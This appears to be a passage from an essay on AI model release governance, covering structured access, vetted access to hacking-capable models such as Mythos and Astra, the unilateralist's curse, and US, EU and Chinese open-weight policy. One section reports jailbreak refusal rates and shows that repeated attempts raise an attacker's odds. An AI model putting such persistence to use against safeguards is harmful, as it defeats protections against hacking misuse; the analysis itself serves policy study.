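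The research-only licence gives scientists the most freedom and the developer the least control. Meta released the first LLaMA under such a licence, and the weights leaked. Fine-tuning through an API is safer for the developer. From December 2021, GPT-3's customers could upload examples of a task, and OpenAI would train a version of the model for them on its own machines.

Shevlane proposed two ways to let outsiders study a model's internals. A researcher could write a program that analyses the model's calculations, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Alternatively, the developer could give trusted researchers a more detailed view if they promised not to reveal anything that would help someone copy the model. Either would recover some of the scientific benefits of published weights. But researchers would have to trust that the developer had run their program on the model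 it sells, and nobody has settled how much researchers could see before they were able to copy the model.

### Mythos and the first fifty partners

Vetted access became much more important in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

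Anthropic offered the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The project's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that built or maintained critical software. It promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and required them to meet its security standards. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a *Financial Times*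 report that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos model that sent risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The American government then used its export-control powers to suspend all access to both models. Members who had passed Anthropic's checks lost a tool they were using because of a decision they had no part in. The government later approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

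Anthropic made access much wider on 6 October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Individuals with a paid subscription could apply for the Defense tier, while the other two were for organisations. Anthropic and the American government jointly reviewed every new applicant for Specialized Access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into that tier.

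It considered what work applicants did, whether it could confirm their identity, how secure their systems were, and whether someone might force them to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly served armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. It also kept the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access.

In late November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams and, through a separate programme, to life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. Google had similarly given selected defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions.

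### What happened to the plan for Astra

OpenAI initially admitted more people than Anthropic did. In April 2026 it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so that people who passed stricter identity checks could use more powerful tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which roughly 40 organisations could use at the time.

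In August OpenAI created two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Blue was for most defenders, and Red was for specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as how to get past a login. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%.

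On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and then widen access through Daybreak Blue. Ordinary paying customers would get Astra with safeguards that blocked such work.

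By the end of November, OpenAI had carried out only part of this plan. Users with only Blue approval still had Astra's standard safeguards. To get fewer refusals, a user had to belong to an organisation with Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also required Red approval, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval. Individuals could not apply for Red approval, although OpenAI had made a few exceptions.

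Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore partly reversed positions since April. An independent security researcher could now apply to use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with some restrictions removed, but could not apply for equivalent access to OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI may have had good reason to be cautious, since it considered Astra more dangerous than any of its earlier models.

An organisation that wanted Daybreak access filled in a form and proved it was a real business. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then checked the applicant's eligibility and suitability, considering the risk, the intended use and how much it could contribute to cybersecurity in general. Buying other OpenAI services did not guarantee access.

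### Choosing the important and the well known

Anthropic's focus on software that affects 100 million people made sense while it could supervise only a few partners. When the Linux Foundation helps repair a flaw in Linux, a small hospital that installs the update benefits without access to Mythos. But the hospital may also use a booking system written for it by a local company, and no partner is likely to check that. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's members, about 200 in all, were at most 0.1% of that number.

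Selection can also distort competition. Glasswing's launch partners included two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so a smaller rival had to compete without a tool that both vendors could use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

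Even approved companies could not freely use the models to serve their own customers. In October, Anthropic accepted applications from security firms whose staff would operate the model for a client, but not yet from firms that wanted to build it into a product. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI had a partner scheme for companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco.

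The developers' best reply is that they started with a few partners and then admitted more. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company has also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help volunteers secure open-source software. It argues that the main difficulty is now confirming and repairing all the flaws that the models report, rather than finding them. If so, admitting thousands more organisations would bring less benefit than one might expect from their number, unless they also helped with repairs.

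### Studying a company with its permission

A researcher who depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid annoying it. OpenAI's priorities for GPT-3 access were reasonable, but they gave the company influence over which questions outsiders could ask about its product. A researcher who wanted to study how well GPT-3 wrote propaganda was less likely to get access than one who studied fairness. OpenAI did not exclude all unwelcome subjects, however, since it gave access to the Middlebury researchers, who had already shown how extremists could use GPT-2.

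*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that such programmes could entrench inequalities between research institutions. It recommends a standard procedure for giving researchers access to different companies' models, so that a university would not have to negotiate with each company separately. It suggests that the NAIRR, an American programme that provides researchers with computing, might be well placed to write this procedure.

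### Requests that slip through

OpenAI tested Astra with hacking requests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This probably exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect abuse and is stricter with accounts that seem risky. Still, a high refusal rate alone is not enough against somebody who keeps trying.

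It is hard to tell when approved users are misusing their access, because a request to break into a company's server looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to the test. OpenAI makes customers promise to attack only systems they own or have permission to test, but it can't easily check that they do. Criminals might also steal an approved account, so from September OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key.

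Stricter monitoring has drawbacks for honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defence against hackers. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests for 30 days by default, which a hospital or bank may not accept. The company plans to let some customers store the requests on their own systems while software checks them for misuse.

### Somebody else at the door

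Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. He doubts that the weak would benefit most from publishing the weights. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't use a freely available surveillance program to watch the boss. A developer that controls access could refuse to supply a repressive government.

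This argument is convincing for surveillance but less so for computer security, where a small charity can use a model to repair its own website without any authority over other people. Anthropic's caution towards police and intelligence customers resembles what Shevlane had in mind. But Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier with the American government, so its programme is unlikely to restrain that government in the same way.

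He proposes taking some decisions about access away from the developers. Governments could set the rules, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or independent civil society bodies could set standards. He also suggests a shared service that would host models from many developers, with experts deciding who may do what with each one. This would help universities that want to share a model safely but can't afford to run an API.

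Anthropic wrote in April that, in the medium term, an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each still decided which applicants to admit. Both explained their criteria, but neither company's rules let a refused applicant appeal to anyone outside the company.

An appeals panel would be easier to create than a shared service, because it would need only the application, the developer's criteria and the developer's reasons for refusing. It could protect a small security firm from a careless decision or from a developer that wanted to favour a business partner. It would be less useful if the criteria were unfair, or if the reasons for a refusal came from secret government intelligence that the panel could not see.

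## Who should decide whether a model is published?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it took some responsibility for what other people might do with its research. Many AI researchers thought this was not part of a scientist's job. Shevlane asked them why, and their answers raise the question of who should take that responsibility instead.

### Is a model knowledge or a machine?

Shevlane asked a senior researcher at a large company, whom he calls Heydan, what someone should do after building a model that would do more harm than good. Heydan could not think of such a case, believing that knowledge benefits the world in the end and that Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman had felt the same about nuclear technology. Shevlane notes that this is a poor example, because Einstein later called his letter recommending that the United States build nuclear weapons the "one great mistake" of his life, and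 Feynman fell into a deep depression after Hiroshima.

Heydan's argument also treats a model as knowledge, but even researchers understand little of what happens inside one. Of 1,449 papers submitted to one leading conference in 2019, only about 10 were about interpreting models. Someone who doesn't understand how a model works can still use it to write propaganda or search people's messages. When Shevlane asked researchers how much AI research could help with surveillance, one said probably all of it and another said over half.

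A Google researcher suggested that AI research might weaken authoritarian governments, because education tends to do so. A banned newspaper may have that effect, but a program that reads citizens' letters is more useful to the police than to the citizens.

### "It's a policy problem"

Other critics of OpenAI accepted that models could do harm but thought governments should deal with it. Frankie, an American researcher, said the way to remedy misuse is to stop the use, which researchers have no power to do. Sam, a doctoral student, thought scientists should explain the risks and leave the solutions to people who understood economics and regulation. Noel, a professor who also worked for a technology company, pointed out that a pen can stab someone in the eye, and argued that society determines whether any technology does harm.

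Charlie, another student, found this incoherent. He told Shevlane that humanity doesn't sit down and choose how to use a tool, because nobody runs the world economy, yet it gives everyone strong incentives.

Frankie and Sam were right that a government can do things a laboratory can't, such as prosecuting a fraudster. But no government can recall published weights, so if researchers publish first and leave the rest to politicians, the politicians have fewer options than they had before publication.

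In *Pretrained AI Models*, a 2019 paper that accompanied the release of CTRL, three Salesforce researchers (Varshney, Keskar and Socher) argued for leaving responsibility with others. They said a model's effects depend mostly on the people who fine-tune it or combine it with other software. They estimated that training the language model RoBERTa cost $60,000, while fine-tuning the similar BERT for a reading test cost $3. They wanted "responsible innovation" to include users. Shevlane objects that they did not explain how to govern users. He also finds it nearly circular for scientists to justify a release by claiming that scientists cannot hold back.

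Robin, one of the OpenAI employees he interviewed, drew the opposite conclusion from the same costs. Because training is expensive, few groups can do it, and each can influence how people use its model. A laboratory that uploads the weights gives up that influence, since anyone can then adapt the model cheaply.

The release of CLIP gives some support to both arguments. OpenAI trained this model to match pictures with captions and released it in stages in 2021, partly because it worried about surveillance. Programmers found that CLIP could also steer an image generator towards a description, such as a painting of Barack Obama by van Gogh. OpenAI had not given much thought to that use, so Salesforce's researchers were right about how much depends on users. But Robin said the staged release had taught OpenAI things it then used in later decisions. A developer that had published everything on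 the first day could have learned the same things, but would have had no release decisions left in which to use them.

Some researchers also thought that alarm harmed the field. Hype might end in disappointment, and one researcher feared that if people thought of lip-reading software as a surveillance tool, it would be hard to raise money for patients with impaired speech. That is a good reason not to exaggerate, but Tyler, a student at Cambridge, told Shevlane that researchers have one conversation about risk among themselves and another in public, and the public can hardly help to decide anything if it hears only the second.

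### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Even if every laboratory takes responsibility and means well, a model may come out that most of them would have withheld. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best for the group.

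Suppose ten laboratories have each built the same model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each studies the risk separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one publishes the model is about 65%, and a single publication is enough to cause the harm. With 20 laboratories, the chance would be about 88%.

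Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winner is the bidder who valued the item most highly, and so may well have paid too much. Likewise, the laboratory that publishes a model is the one with the lowest estimate of the danger.

The laboratories could agree on a different rule. In the next table, each laboratory also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release dangerous.

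| Rule for publishing | A harmful model gets out | A beneficial model stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may publish | 65% | Almost never |
| At least two must think it safe | 26% | Almost never |
| At least six must think it safe | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must think it safe | Almost never | 65% |

In the last row, any laboratory can block a release, so the most fearful one decides for all of them. Laboratories then withhold useful models as often as they would release harmful ones under the first rule.

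A majority vote does so well here only because the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, right or wrong, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time. The example also leaves out money. A company that expects to gain customers by publishing has a reason to find its model safe, which would make the first rule fail even more often.

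A laboratory that thinks a model is safe, but sees nine others withholding theirs, has some reason to doubt its own judgement. The EA Forum (2022), a website about doing good effectively, lists talking to the others, deciding as a group and deferring to the group as ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy did roughly this in 2019, when he talked to OpenAI and then withheld his copy of GPT-2.

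Bostrom and colleagues call for a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would give more weight to what the group thinks. They concede that history does not clearly support it, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. Dissenters have often been right, and making them wait for everyone else to agree would have prevented some good things too. OpenGPT-2 may be an example. The students who built it ignored larger groups' restraint, and nobody has found that much harm followed.

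### Questions for researchers to ask themselves

Somebody has to organise a vote, and in 2019 the Partnership on AI was the obvious candidate because of its mixed membership. Its staff were writing a list of questions for researchers deciding whether to publish, including why they might come to regret the release within a year and how their work might have changed society in 20 years.

Salesforce consulted the Partnership about CTRL, and wrote in its paper that the experts had drawn on processes that "incorporate a broad set of values from across society". But Shevlane found that Salesforce had dealt only with the Partnership's own staff, who had no procedure for consulting member organisations and did not recommend that Salesforce publish. The company answered the questions privately, sent the staff a summary of its conclusions and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The staff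 also had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Shevlane describes the process as private, structured self-reflection.

The questions were still useful, since a team that has to imagine regretting a release may notice something it had missed. In 2021 the Partnership published broader voluntary recommendations, including that conferences should consider possible harms when they review papers. Its 2023 guidance on large models, also voluntary, advised developers of the most capable ones to begin with restricted access or a staged release.

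Conferences have slightly more power, because researchers need publications for their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the possible effects of their work on society, good and bad. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. The requirement made thousands of researchers think about the subject at least briefly, but conferences review papers too late to control the spread of a model. Authors often put a paper online while the conference is still reviewing it, and may upload the model too. A company can also skip the conference, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2 on its own website.

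### America tests the models it could recall

Governments can impose rules as well as make requests, but the United States began with a consultation. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), issued on President Biden's instructions, invited comments in February 2024 on the risks and benefits of open weights and on possible rules. That July, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available.

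NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and did not claim to have shown that open weights were safe. It admitted that it could say little about future models, and recommended collecting better evidence and preparing responses in advance.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

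The US government became more willing to intervene in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find software flaws. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Trump also signed an order that month creating voluntary reviews of new models. But on 4 August, officials told the leading companies at a private meeting that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which added that the programme's rules might never become public.

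For safety, exempting open models is backwards, because they need testing before release more than other models do. The practical defence is that Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer their models, so the reviews would have delayed mainly American ones, and that officials can test any open model after downloading it. They did this with Kimi K3, but only after it was available for anyone to download.

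The US government also considered stronger measures. In July the White House was leaning towards banning particular Chinese models rather than all of them, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same report said that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the industry's letter in favour of open weights.

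A ban or licence might face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A ban or licence would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right points. The government could pursue a cloud company that rents out a banned model much more easily than a person who keeps a copy at home.

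### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act lets developers decide whether to publish but imposes duties on them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

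A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence does not have to write most of the documentation, though it must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. It loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

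The limit affects existing open models. The largest Chinese ones took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, about twice the European threshold, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Some smaller models probably don't qualify for the exemption either, because their licences restrict who may sell or use them.

Under these rules, a company that publishes a very large model must test it for dangers rather than leave users to discover them. But it doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish, so any fine for careless testing would come after the release.

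### China keeps a hand on the tap

China's government has praised open models more warmly than any other government, and Chinese companies publish the best ones. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi then turned to keeping AI secure and controllable, and thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Officials had already discussed limits on foreign access to Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

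On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of their strongest models. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, and a model that met any one of them would need a licence: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a somewhat narrower rule, limited to models trained on "important data" whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. By 20 October no Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others had passed two trillion weights.

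Publishing weights would remain fairly easy. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, so a company could go ahead as soon as it had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Technology that was already public would need no licence, which gave companies a reason to publish before the rules took effect. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The registration requirement began immediately, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

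Some developers became more cautious anyway. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights and Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model. The timing suggests that the proposal influenced them, but they had other reasons too. Alibaba sells access to its models, and in October the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

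The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Another firm, Akin, had warned in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was unclear which activities companies had to register. Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was letting open models flow while making clear that it could stop them. Even with an automatic licence, the state would learn of a release in advance, which is more than the American government asked of open developers in August.

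### Where the public comes in

If "democratising" AI includes giving people a say in its governance, none of these arrangements does it very well. A developer that decides alone doesn't have to consult anyone. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI but not the public. The American government invited public comments in 2024, but in 2026 it told the companies its decision in a closed meeting. China took comments for a month, but its citizens cannot vote the government out if it ignores what they say.

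The European Union comes closest to giving the public a say. An elected parliament debated and passed the AI Act, and voters who dislike it can elect people who will change it. But this influence is indirect and limited to the general rules. When a company decides whether to publish a particular model, Europeans have no more say than anyone else. People in most other countries have less influence overall, because a model published in Beijing or California reaches them even if their own governments object.

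Thresholds can also make a political choice look like a technical one. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, whom Shevlane cites, argues that the biologists treated the problem as one of laboratory accidents, and so left out ecologists and the people their work might affect. Experts can determine whether a model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra fraud is acceptable in return for cheaper software.

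A government could put that question to a randomly chosen group of citizens, who would first hear from developers, security experts and victims of fraud. Experts could then turn the citizens' answer into tests that every developer has to pass before publishing a model. The citizens would need months to deliberate properly, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones, so they could set rules for future models but not rule on each release.
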